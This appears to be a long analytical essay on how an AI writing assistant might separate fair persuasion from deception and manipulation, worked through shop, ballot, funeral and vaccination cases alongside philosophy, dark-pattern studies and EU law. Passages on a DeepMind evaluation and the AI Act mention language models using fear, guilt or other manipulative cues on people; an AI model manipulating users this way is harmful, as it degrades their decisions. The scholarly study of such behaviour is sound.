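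Deception is easy to recognise when somebody invents a person, but harder to recognise when every statement is true. Suppose the organiser's letter warns older voters that burglary in their district rose by 50% last year. The figure is right, because burglaries went from two to three. The reader will conclude that her street is becoming dangerous, and the organiser wants her to. This is deception if the word means deliberately causing a false belief. But suppose the letter lists the measure's benefits and leaves out its cost. The reader can see that the letter comes from one side and can expect the other side to bring up the cost.

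One way to separate these cases is to imagine adding the missing fact. Adding "from two to three" overturns the conclusion the reader had drawn, while adding the cost gives her something to weigh against the benefits. The test is useful, but an assistant that applies it has to guess what readers will infer and what the campaigner intends, rather than just compare statements with facts. In politics, each side finds the other's leaflets misleading, so an assistant that defined "misleading" broadly would end up applying the kind of vague disinformation rule that free speech researchers object to.

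The shop owner might end her sale at midnight on Sunday just to make people hurry. If the price goes up on Monday, she has deceived nobody, since shoppers know that shops choose their own sale dates. But if she opens an identical sale on Monday morning, she has misled them, even though the first sale ended on time. She would also deceive them if she had three hundred coats and listed three at a time so that "only 3 left" was true of the web page.

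A real deadline might leave the shopper only five minutes, too little time to compare prices or think about whether she needs a coat. Under the deception view, this is acceptable because she believes nothing false. Defenders of the view can reply that she knows how little time she has and can close the page, which is a reasonable answer if she is buying a coat but a poor one if she is taking out a loan.

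The view is weakest when the audience is grieving. A funeral company might read the death notices and write to each widow within the week, truthfully mentioning that some families later wish they had bought a better coffin. The widow knows who is writing and the letter tells her nothing false, so the view allows the assistant to write it. Many people would find that letter worse than a small lie about coats. A defender could object that the letter implies her husband would have minded a plain coffin, but a careful copywriter can remove that implication and keep the effect.

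The defender's other option is to admit that the letter is wrong for some reason besides dishonesty. Anthropic seems to agree that such reasons exist. It bans abusive practices that exploit people's age, disability or particular circumstances, and products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour by impairing people's decisions. There would be little reason to add "manipulative" if deception were the only thing wrong with a campaign.

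The view works better for appeals to fear, because fear can be accurate. A frightening description of measles may correct a parent's false belief that it is just a rash. But a photograph of one gravely ill child may mislead her into thinking that most infected children end up in intensive care. A leaflet can address this by giving the odds of needing intensive care next to the photograph.

### The coats, the letters and the leaflet

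On this view, the assistant writes most of the shop owner's page, including a countdown clock that shows a real deadline and a stock count tied to her inventory. It is stricter about "everyone in your town is buying" than it would be if the law were the only line, because readers will conclude that the coat is selling well locally, which is false if she has sold only two. The assistant can offer a line that gives the number of local buyers this winter, with the number left blank for her to fill in.

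The assistant gives the organiser his list of fears and his letters, as long as each letter is accurate and names the campaign behind it. He can't sign the parents' letter "Mothers for Better Schools" if there is no such group. The assistant should also compare the letters. If older voters read that the measure's money will pay for police, and parents read that the same money will pay for teachers, at least one group will be misinformed, even if neither letter looks false on its own. If he asks for the false letter about class sizes, the assistant declines to write it.

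A good cause doesn't exempt the health department. It may describe measles in frightening detail if the detail is accurate. The assistant can write that most local families vaccinate if the department's records show that 85% do, but not if they show 45%. At 45%, the department also can't use a national figure to suggest that the local rate is similar. It could instead report that local vaccinations rose last year, if they did, or ask a local doctor to explain under her own name why she vaccinated her children. If the leaflet falsely said "most", a parent who later found the real figure would have a reason to doubt the rest of it, including what it says about the vaccine. Some people will still think the false claim is justified if it prevents an outbreak.

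## The view that the line is influence that gets around judgment

People who think an assistant should refuse to write the funeral company's truthful letter object that it reaches the widow in the week when she is least able to weigh what it says. They hold that a campaign can be truthful and still be wrong if it gets around people's judgment. Getting around judgment is the usual rough definition of manipulation, but an assistant needs a more exact one, because too wide a definition would make it refuse much ordinary advertising and too narrow a definition would let it write the letter.

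### Four definitions and their counterexamples

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. They imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. One group of friends parades martinis in front of her. She may give in, but she knows what they are doing and can argue with herself about it. Other friends want to keep her sober, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She stays sober, as she thinks she should, without knowing that her friends meant her to see the articles. Susser and colleagues think only the second group manipulated her.

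An influence can be open even if people can't explain the psychology behind it. Smokers can guess why health officials put disgusting pictures on cigarette packets. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers. Susser and colleagues are less sure about Minnesota, which truthfully told its citizens that 90% of them pay their taxes. They think this may have been manipulative if readers couldn't tell what the message was for. The health department's statement about local parents is the same kind of message, so it would be safer to state that the leaflet aims to raise vaccination rates.

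But many tactics that people call manipulative hide nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone and makes his aim plain. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that if the colleague cannot resist, the employee has coerced her, and if she can, she has simply acted on bad reasons. Their reply is consistent, but their definition probably doesn't count the funeral company's letter as manipulative, because the company signs it and obviously wants to sell a coffin.

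*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation by the state of mind that the influence is meant to produce. A belief ought to be true, an emotion ought to suit the situation, and attention ought to go to what matters for the choice. Manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. The definition covers lies, and it also covers the accurate letter about a 50% rise in burglary, because a rise from two burglaries to three is no reason for alarm.

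This view has trouble with emotional blackmail. If a man threatens to sulk unless his friend lends him money, and he means it, she believes something true and her worry about the friendship is reasonable. Noggle has since widened his account to include pressure that leads people to act against their own better judgment. Philosophers also disagree about whose standards count. Noggle's original version uses the manipulator's own, so an organiser who was terrified of burglars could send wildly exaggerated letters without manipulating anyone. Other philosophers use an objective standard. An assistant would have to do the same, because it can look up a burglary rate but can't check how afraid the organiser is.

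Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be quite open, and that the fault is in the manipulator's attitude of not caring whether his method shows people a reason to do what he wants. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators are cunning. His example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, without much interest in whether anyone believes it.

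This definition suits campaigns that test their messages automatically. Suppose the ballot organiser has an assistant write forty letters, posts each to a hundred voters and then sends everyone else the one that brought in the most pledges. The most frightening letter might win without anyone having chosen to frighten voters or asked whether the fear was a reason to support the measure. But Klenk's definition also counts some people who seem harmless as manipulators. A clerk at the health department might copy an accurate paragraph about measles because her manager wants better figures, without wondering whether it gives parents a reason to vaccinate. The paragraph does give them one, and few people would say she manipulated them.

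The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), describes manipulation roughly as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He doubts that any precise definition captures the everyday idea, and wants an approximate one good enough to support a legal right against the worst practices, including some kinds of "sludge", such as making a subscription deliberately hard to cancel. The nagging teenager is a counterexample to this definition too, since he tricks nobody.

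An earlier definition by Sunstein left out trickery and counted influence as manipulative if it didn't "sufficiently" engage people's capacity for reflection. That is too broad. A man who wears a good suit to a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes can't justify, without engaging anyone's reflection, but hardly anyone would call him a manipulator. Susser and colleagues add that "sufficiently" involves an unstated value judgment about how much reflection a person is owed. The word "respect" in the newer version involves a similar one. A court that dealt only with flagrant cases could use either definition despite this problem, but an assistant will get doubtful cases every day.

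### Manipulating people with good reasons

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), Gorin argues that people can be manipulated with good reasons, which would mean that a campaign isn't safe just because it offers them. He imagines that James will inherit a fortune when Jacques dies. James knows that Jacques believes in God and would see no point in living if he stopped, so he gives Jacques rational arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them through, accepts them and kills himself, as James had hoped. James influenced Jacques through his reason, without getting around it. In later work, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", which can happen while the victim reasons perfectly well.

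An organiser could do something similar on a smaller scale. He might privately think the ballot measure useless and still send parents a sound argument about class sizes because it wins votes. A sincere organiser could send the same letter, so if Gorin is right, nobody can tell from the letter alone whether it is manipulative. It seems reasonable for an assistant to ignore motives it can't see, since the parents can examine the same argument either way. But if a user explains that he wants to talk a relative into despair, the quality of his arguments is no reason to help.

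### Crisp and the TARES test on advertising

Arrington thought that advertising could control people but seldom did. In *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (1987), the philosopher Roger Crisp replied that persuasive advertising, unlike informative advertising, overrides people's autonomy. Someone who buys a jacket after reading about a clothes sale wants it for its colour, style or material. Persuasive adverts instead tie a product to unconscious wishes for power, status or sex, or repeat its name again and again. Crisp thought that these adverts create a desire without leaving the buyer a real decision, and that a buyer who learned where the desire came from would reject it. His extreme case was a New Jersey cinema said to have sold more ice cream after flashing adverts too briefly for anyone to notice.

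The case of subliminal advertising doesn't help Crisp much, because its powers are almost certainly greatly exaggerated. In ordinary adverts the appeal to status is easy to see, and a man who buys an expensive watch to look successful may know why he wants it. *Autonomy and online manipulation* objects more generally that people can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technique takes away their autonomy needs evidence. Crisp therefore goes too far in condemning a whole type of advertising. His jacket comparison is still useful, because a copywriter can ask whether an advert makes people want the product for anything that is true of it.

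*The TARES Test* (2001), by Sherry Baker and David Martinson, offers professional persuaders a longer checklist. The letters stand for the truthfulness of the message, the authenticity of the persuader, respect for the audience, the equity of the appeal and social responsibility. Suppose a company in a city of 100,000 homes advertises burglar alarms with a photograph of a smashed window above a child's bed and the words "Burglars broke into 300 homes in this city last year. Is yours next?"

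The number is correct, but truthfulness in this test also requires telling readers that 997 homes in every thousand had no break-in. Authenticity concerns whether the people behind the advert would stand by it, for example by urging their own parents to buy the alarm on the same grounds. The photograph does badly on respect because it contains no information about alarms and encourages readers to stop thinking. Equity concerns whether the company is taking unfair advantage of its customers. It knows far more about burglary than they do, and the advert will work best on frail people who live alone. Social responsibility covers the effects on everyone else, including neighbours who become suspicious of each other without being any safer.

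An assistant could rewrite the advert to give the rate, the price and the kinds of break-in that an alarm prevents. The new version would probably sell fewer alarms. These changes address truthfulness, respect and much of equity, which an assistant can judge from the text and a few facts. The assistant can't judge authenticity that way and can only ask about it. The effect on the neighbours is important, but it doesn't involve getting around the reader's judgment.

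### Google DeepMind's definition and eight cues

AI developers need a definition that they can apply to thousands of answers. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) proposes one with three parts. An output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to subvert or degrade their decision-making. The definition includes text that one person gets from an AI and uses word for word on another, so it covers the organiser's letters.

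El-Sayed and colleagues separate the harm done by the process of persuasion from the harm done by its outcome. A leaflet that bullies a parent into a wise decision harms her only through the process. They focus on process because outcomes are hard to predict and people disagree more about which ones are harmful. They also admit that the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may give a client good medical evidence for exercise and shame him about his body in the same conversation.

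In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) took eight cues from this work and counted how often a Google model used them in conversation. Their definitions differ in a way that matters for campaigns.

| Cue | What it covers | Must something be false, exaggerated or unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Stirring up excessive negative emotions by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones | Yes |
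| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel she has done wrong or caused harm, or would do so by failing to act | No |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of a person, a group or society | No |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing someone to decide by stressing limited time or creating a sense of scarcity | The name implies it, but the definition does not |
| False promises | Tempting someone with a reward that is very unlikely and that the speaker cannot ensure | Yes |
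| Othering and maligning | Setting an in-group against an out-group with bad qualities, including scapegoating | Blame must be unfair to count as scapegoating |
| Doubt in one's environment | Making someone doubt information from other people or from institutions such as the news | No |
| Doubt in one's perception | Questioning someone's views, abilities or memory, including gaslighting | No |

An honest description of a real danger doesn't count as an appeal to fear, but an honest reminder of a real harm can count as an appeal to guilt. A doctor who tells a man that his smoking is making his daughter's asthma worse may well make him feel guilty, and arguably he should. Similarly, a clock that counts down to the true end of a sale fits the wording of the urgency cue, and a warning to a voter that a website invents its news fits the wording about doubt.

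This matters little in research that compares how often a model uses the cues under different instructions. Akbulut and colleagues studied a model talking to people and left out its use as a tool for writing campaigns. But an assistant trained to avoid all eight cues as worded would refuse a good deal of honest work. The cues are also hard to spot in borderline cases. The language model that graded the answers was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples but matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set. And the cues don't reliably work, since conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds.

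### When pressure is also evidence

Fear can help people understand a danger. A parent who hears that measles is spreading at her child's school and feels nothing has probably not taken it in. Most people don't seem to find graphic pictures of smoking's effects manipulative, even when the smoker learns no new facts from them. Moral appeals can also work largely through feeling, as when someone asks a bully how he would like to be bullied. An assistant that refused to write that question would misunderstand good judgment.

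Telling people what a majority thinks or does can also influence them by informing their judgment or by getting around it. Some of the students who went along with the majority in Asch's experiments believed it was right, and others just didn't want to stand out. Similarly, a true sentence about what most parents do can inform one reader and make another afraid of what people will think.

Noggle's standards suggest that an appeal to emotion is fair when the emotion fits the facts and the facts bear on the choice. The letter about three burglaries fails because the fear doesn't fit the facts. If burglary is common but the ballot measure only extends library hours, the fear fits the facts but has nothing to do with the vote. A frightening account of measles during a local outbreak meets both conditions. So does the news that most local parents vaccinate, if it is true, because many of them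 had to weigh the same decision. This test is much better than banning emotion, and it gives an assistant facts to look for.

The line is harder to draw when the question is how much emotion a campaign should evoke. Suppose a disease kills one infected child in a thousand. No calculation turns that number into the right amount of fear, and sensible parents will differ. A photograph of a sick child might raise a complacent parent's worry to a reasonable level but leave an anxious parent unable to sleep, and the department prints one leaflet for both. Some readers will remember only the picture, even with the odds printed beside it.

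A campaign can also choose which well-founded fears to appeal to. Suppose 2% of the money from a ballot measure would go to police patrols and the rest to roads, and a voter with good reason to fear burglary gets a letter only about the patrols. Her fear fits the facts and has some bearing on her vote, but the letter has directed nearly all her attention to 2% of the spending. Noggle's standard for attention handles this case better than his standard for emotion, but to apply it the assistant has to know what the measure does and decide how one-sided a campaign letter may be.

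The widow is the worst case for the test. Under it, the company may appeal to her grief, because the grief fits the facts and bears on what sort of funeral she wants. But it seems wrong for the company to count on grief leaving her too tired to compare prices. The philosopher Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes playing on a person's supposed weakness, and the test needs a similar condition. One way to check for this is to ask whether the campaign would still work if she read the letter with her sister and got two other quotes. A plain price list would still work, but a letter about other families' regrets might not.

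Even so, the assistant would be guessing about the state of someone it has never met. Many widows run the household accounts and would resent a company that wrote to them as if they were helpless. The addition works best when the user's request describes the weakness, for instance by asking for a letter that will arrive before the family has had time to think.

### What the assistant would write

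On this view, the assistant would build most of the page the shop owner wants. It can give the true number of coats in stock and the true end of the sale, because these are facts about the purchase, and a shopper who reads on Friday that the sale ends on Sunday has time to think. It wouldn't add a timer that gives each visitor five minutes from opening the page, even if the price really goes up afterwards, because the timer's only purpose is to stop the visitor from looking elsewhere. It can mention how many local people have bought the coat, but it would leave out any hint that the shopper will look odd without one.

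The ballot organiser would have to change his plan to divide voters by what they fear, because it starts from what will move them. The assistant would offer to divide them by what the measure would do for them instead. Parents could still get a letter about schools. The burglary letter could go out if break-ins are common in the district and the measure does something substantial about them, but it should give the actual figures.

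Defenders of this view would still disagree about a woman who gets that letter because a file marks her as anxious. By Noggle's standards, there might be nothing wrong with her state of mind if she lives in a dangerous street. Susser and colleagues would have reason to object, because she doesn't know how the campaign chose her. The organiser could say in the letter that it is going to every household in the districts with the most break-ins, but that would be true only if the organiser chose voters by district and threw away the file.

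The health department may frighten parents about measles as long as the leaflet gives the odds and describes the vaccine's own risks fairly. It may also report that most local parents vaccinate, if that is true, but the assistant would decline to add "Don't be the only parent in the class who said no". Guilt is a harder case. An unvaccinated child can pass measles to a baby too young for the vaccine, and a parent who learns this may feel guilty about waiting. The wording of DeepMind's guilt cue could cover a statement of this risk, but the statement is true and bears directly on the parent's decision, so the assistant would include it. It would leave out "Could you live with yourself?" because the question adds no information about measles.

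## The view that the audience's interests decide

Many employers enrol new staff in a pension automatically and let anyone leave by filling in a form. Most people who stay in never weighed it up and just didn't get round to leaving. The scheme bypasses their judgment, yet hardly anyone calls it manipulation, because most people want to have saved for old age. A software company that pre-ticks a box for a $5 monthly support plan relies on the same inertia, and its customers are annoyed when they notice.

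Someone who shares both reactions may conclude that the technique matters less than its effect on the audience. On this view, an assistant should help with a campaign that makes its audience better off and decline one that makes them worse off. What counts as better depends on the audience's own goals, so a dietitian's approval isn't enough to justify a campaign against cake.

### Nudges and the publicity test

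Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler gave the best-known defence of such steering in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, while leaving every option open and easy to take. Thaler and Sunstein imagine a woman who runs school cafeterias and finds that the order of the food affects what children take. She could put the fruit first, or the cake, or the food from a supplier who bribes her. Even a random order would affect what some children take. Since she can't avoid steering the children, they think she should steer them towards what is good for them. With adults, the aim is to make people better off as they themselves would judge it.

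This argument applies better to cafeterias than to campaigns. A cafeteria has to put its food in some order, but sending a letter is optional. So is adding a countdown clock to the shop owner's page, although she does have to put one of her coats at the top.

Thaler and Sunstein also borrow a safeguard from the philosopher John Rawls. They say a government should not use a method that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens, and they recommend the same test to private firms. The employer passes because he can tell his staff that people tend to put off saving, so he enrolled them automatically. The software company could hardly tell its customers that it ticked the box because most of them wouldn't notice. Sponsors must be able to defend the method if someone asks, but they don't have to explain it every time they use it.

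An assistant can apply this publicity test without knowing much about the audience, by asking the user whether he would mind if his customers read the request. The result depends on who defends the campaign, since a shameless sponsor will defend anything. The funeral company might say that its letter to the widow gives families useful information. A better test is whether the recipients would accept that explanation, and many widows would not.

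### Hausman and Welch's objection and Barnhill's definition

In *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue that keeping every option open protects only one kind of freedom, because people also have a claim to control their own deliberation. Using flaws in people's thinking to steer them reduces that control, even if they could have chosen differently and end up better off. Hausman and Welch don't object to nudges that only inform or warn people, and they accept that some others are justified. But they think a government that sets out to shape its citizens' choices by using these flaws treats them with disrespect. They think it matters whether a cafeteria's cake is at the front by chance or because somebody put it there to influence customers, even though something will always influence a choice.

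A defender of nudges can reply that control over one's own thinking is one of the audience's interests. The pension scheme then takes something from workers, but the loss is small compared with an income at seventy, and a worker who learns about the default and keeps it has regained most of the control. This reply seems right, but it means the assistant can't consider only money and health when judging whether a campaign does people good.

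In *What Is Manipulation?* (2014), the philosopher Anne Barnhill adds self-interest to Noggle's definition. She counts an influence as manipulative only if it makes people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short in ways that are typically against their self-interest, or likely to be so in the circumstances. If a coach tells a nervous runner that she looks unbeatable, she may become more confident than the evidence warrants. But a little overconfidence usually helps in a race, so on Barnhill's account the coach probably hasn't manipulated her. A guide who flatters a tired walker into crossing a glacier has manipulated the walker, because overconfidence there is dangerous.

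The word "typically" is useful for an assistant, which has to judge a method by what it tends to do to readers it will never meet. It also means that a swindle still counts as manipulation if one victim happens to make money. The definition does have an awkward consequence. If a daughter makes her father feel excessively guilty until he sees a doctor about his chest pains, many people would say that she manipulated him and was right to.

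### Dark patterns on shopping sites

Dark patterns are designs that trick or press people into choices they would not otherwise make. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. Dark patterns often use the same tools as nudges, such as defaults and extra steps, to benefit the seller. The DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) traces them to a conflict of interests between providers, who want people's time, attention and money, and users, who want to run their own lives online.

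Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, measured how common dark patterns are on shopping sites. Their software visited about 11,000 English-language sites, put products in the basket and went as far as the checkout, and the researchers then sorted the text it had collected. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11.1% of those visited, according to *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022). The true share was probably higher, because the method missed tricks that depended on pictures or layout.

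| Category | What the shopper meets | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Messages about low stock or high demand | 679 |
| Urgency | Countdown clocks and offers that end soon | 481 |
| Social proof | Notices of what other shoppers are buying, and testimonials of unclear origin | 325 |
| Misdirection | Trick questions, pressure to buy dearer versions, and buttons such as "No thanks, I hate saving money" | 270 |
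| Obstruction | Subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel | 31 |
| Sneaking | Products, costs or subscriptions that appear without the shopper's asking | 26 |
| Forced action | Having to open an account or share data to finish a task | 6 |

More than four fifths of these used scarcity, urgency or social proof, the techniques on the coat page. But Mathur and colleagues counted low-stock messages whether or not they were true, and "only 3 left" can help a shopper when it is true. They checked for deception separately and found it on 183 sites. On about 140 of them, a countdown clock reset itself or ran out without the offer ending. They also found 22 companies that sold such features ready-made to shops, whose owners can now ask an AI assistant for them instead.

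### Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested whether these designs change what people agree to. They surveyed American adults about privacy, then falsely told them that they had been signed up for identity theft protection, free for six months and then charged monthly. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw the choices "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and anyone who tried to decline had to get past loaded wording and give a reason. A third group also had to view pages about identity theft that they couldn't skip for ten seconds, then answer a confusing question about whether they were sure.

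In the first group, 11.3% took the plan, compared with 25.8% of people shown the mild design and 41.9% of those shown the aggressive one. The aggressive design made people angry, but the mild one caused little resentment, so a seller might do best with pressure that customers barely notice. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild design.

These figures don't prove that anyone was worse off, since some of the people who accepted may have needed the plan. Raising the price from $2.99 to $8.99 a month made no real difference to how many accepted. This is better evidence of harm, because people choosing according to their own interests should have cared about the increase.

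In a second experiment with more than 3,700 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested each technique separately. Hiding the price in small print, asking trick questions and putting obstacles in the way worked best. Telling people what others had chosen worked moderately well, and telling them to act now didn't increase sales at all. An assistant that wants to prevent harm may therefore have more reason to worry about a confusing cancellation page than about the clock above the coats.

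### Amazon Prime

The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its paid membership. It alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their informed consent, partly by making the button for buying without Prime harder to find. Cancelling took at least six clicks across four pages with fifteen options. Amazon staff called this process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

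In September 2025, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before telling them the terms. Days into the trial that followed, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and to refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million people. It also agreed to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and to make cancelling easy.

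Many members like Prime and would have joined anyway, so the settlement had to identify those who had lost out. It gave automatic refunds to people who had joined through certain pages and then used no more than three of Prime's benefits in a year. Few of them had lost much. The refund fund comes to about $43 a person, which hardly anyone would go to court over.

### What the EU AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act contains a version of the interests view. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned certain kinds of manipulation by AI. The ban covers developers who put a system on the market and businesses that use it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, explain the other conditions a practice must meet to be illegal.

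The ban applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice. Manipulative ones typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a difficult situation, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the system to use such a technique, because a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. It can also apply when people know about the technique but can't resist it.

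The technique must then materially distort behaviour, which means that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The Commission normally asks how an average member of the targeted group would react. An authority can act before the distortion happens if it is likely.

Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission weighs how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be undone. By this reasoning, a chatbot that used subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking would be outside the ban, because the benefit to their health outweighs some temporary discomfort. The outcome matters more than the method in this example. Thaler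 and Sunstein reject subliminal influence even for good ends, because people can't monitor influence they can't see. Their position seems wiser, since a smoker who never notices the technique won't notice if the company starts using it to sell him something.

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. Persuaders may appeal to emotion as well as reason if they are open about their aims, give accurate information and leave people free to decide. Using AI to match adverts to people's preferences is not manipulative in itself, and a company that complies with data protection and consumer law is less likely to break the ban. But the Commission counts it as manipulation when a system secretly detects customers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

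Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or particular social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a significantly harmful way. Under this clause, nobody has to show that the system impaired an informed decision, on the assumption that these people are less able to protect themselves. One of the Commission's examples is a system that advertises predatory loans to people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money. Temporary unemployment or debt can count as a vulnerable situation, but loneliness does not, because it can happen to anyone. Bereavement can also happen to anyone, so the clause probably doesn't protect the widow unless the company is also exploiting her age, though Article 5(1)(a) might still protect her.

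It is less clear how far the Act applies to an assistant that drafts a letter, since the user sends it. The Commission does give the example of a system that uses a person's data to write highly persuasive messages. It also expects developers to take measures against significant harm to people other than the user. According to a summary of these duties on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, developers of general-purpose AI should build in safeguards, forbid their customers to use it for banned practices and give instructions on human oversight.

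Even so, the ban will rarely stop an ordinary campaign. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold of significant harm as high and partly subjective, and notes that profiling voters could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. A false stock count on a page selling coats would almost certainly not meet that threshold.

### The Digital Fairness Act

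Consumer law has no such threshold, and the EU may soon make it stricter. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the 2005 directive predates the attention economy, influencer marketing and personalisation. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force.

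The proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid any trader to run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The existing ban on dark patterns in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms, so it doesn't apply to the coat shop's own website. A blacklist would name designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to it without new legislation. Stanciuc, in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), reports that the list has ten entries, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Free trials could become paid subscriptions only if the customer actively agreed, and cancelling online would take only a few clicks. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

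The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The proposal adds any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment, which describes the widow well. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances as well as because they belong to a category. They also point out that the Act, despite its title, covers offline selling, so it would apply to the funeral company's letter even if it came by post.

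Other parts of the proposal are narrower. It would ban adverts based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health or religion. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the proposal's article on advertising. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable, which protects privacy but also lets them avoid finding out. Writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the plan still leaves users too much of the work of protecting themselves.

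### Guessing what strangers want

A trader can at least study its customers, but an assistant knows them only through what one user tells it. One reader of the coat page may be wearing a jacket with a broken zip, while another is behind on her rent and already owns three coats. The page can help the first and harm the second, and neither the assistant nor the shop owner can tell them apart.

The assistant can look for evidence of how the page affects readers as a whole. If customers returned a third of last year's coats, the page was probably selling to people who didn't want one. Complaints, cancellations and unused subscriptions are similar evidence, and the shop owner may have the figures. The assistant can also consider how many customers would still buy if they knew the full price and terms from the start.

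Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of a campaign has the same weakness as Arrington's first test, since the campaign may have produced their approval too. A smoker who has quit may be grateful for a campaign he once resented, but a man who has joined a cult may feel the same about the campaign that recruited him. Approval counts for more when people know how the campaign influenced them, so the interests view needs the publicity test.

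This view also risks letting the assistant substitute its own idea of a good life for the audience's. It might refuse to advertise lottery tickets, burgers or a watch that costs a month's wages because it thinks people shouldn't buy them. Those who would leave the decision to the user and the law would rightly object, because on this view the buyers' own goals are supposed to settle the matter. When the assistant doesn't know those goals, it should presume that adults have their own reasons for buying things. That presumption is much weaker if the user says he is targeting people who can't stop gambling.

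### Small losses to many people

Suppose a fake countdown clock costs each of a million shoppers €10. Together they lose €10 million, but hardly any of them suffers significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but also require the effect on each individual to be material and significant. An assistant that drew the line in the same place could help with many scams that take only a small sum from each person.

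The total harm can be large. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more a year. Domínguez de Olazábal reports the Commission's estimate that its new measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. That is roughly €30 a year for each of the approximately 450 million people in the EU.

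An assistant has more reason than a single copywriter to count small harms, because it gives similar answers to thousands of shops. But adding up every small harm is also a mistake. A countdown clock that irritates a million people for one second each wastes more than eleven days in total, and nobody would ban clocks for that. It makes more sense to add up only the losses caused by the unfair part of a campaign, such as money people spent because the clock was fake. The assistant can then compare those losses with what the seller would lose by removing the unfair part. An honest seller loses nothing by setting a clock to the right time, so even a small loss to each shopper is enough reason to insist on it.

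### How the three requests fare

The assistant would make the shop owner's page with an accurate stock count and countdown clock. It would also suggest putting a free 30-day return offer beside the clock, so that anyone who bought in a hurry can change their mind. The false "only 3 left" is a harder case for this view than for the deception view. If the coats are warm and cheap, most buyers may be pleased with them, and the assistant can't show that the lie left them worse off. It has to rely instead on the publicity test, which the owner would fail if a customer asked to check the stock.

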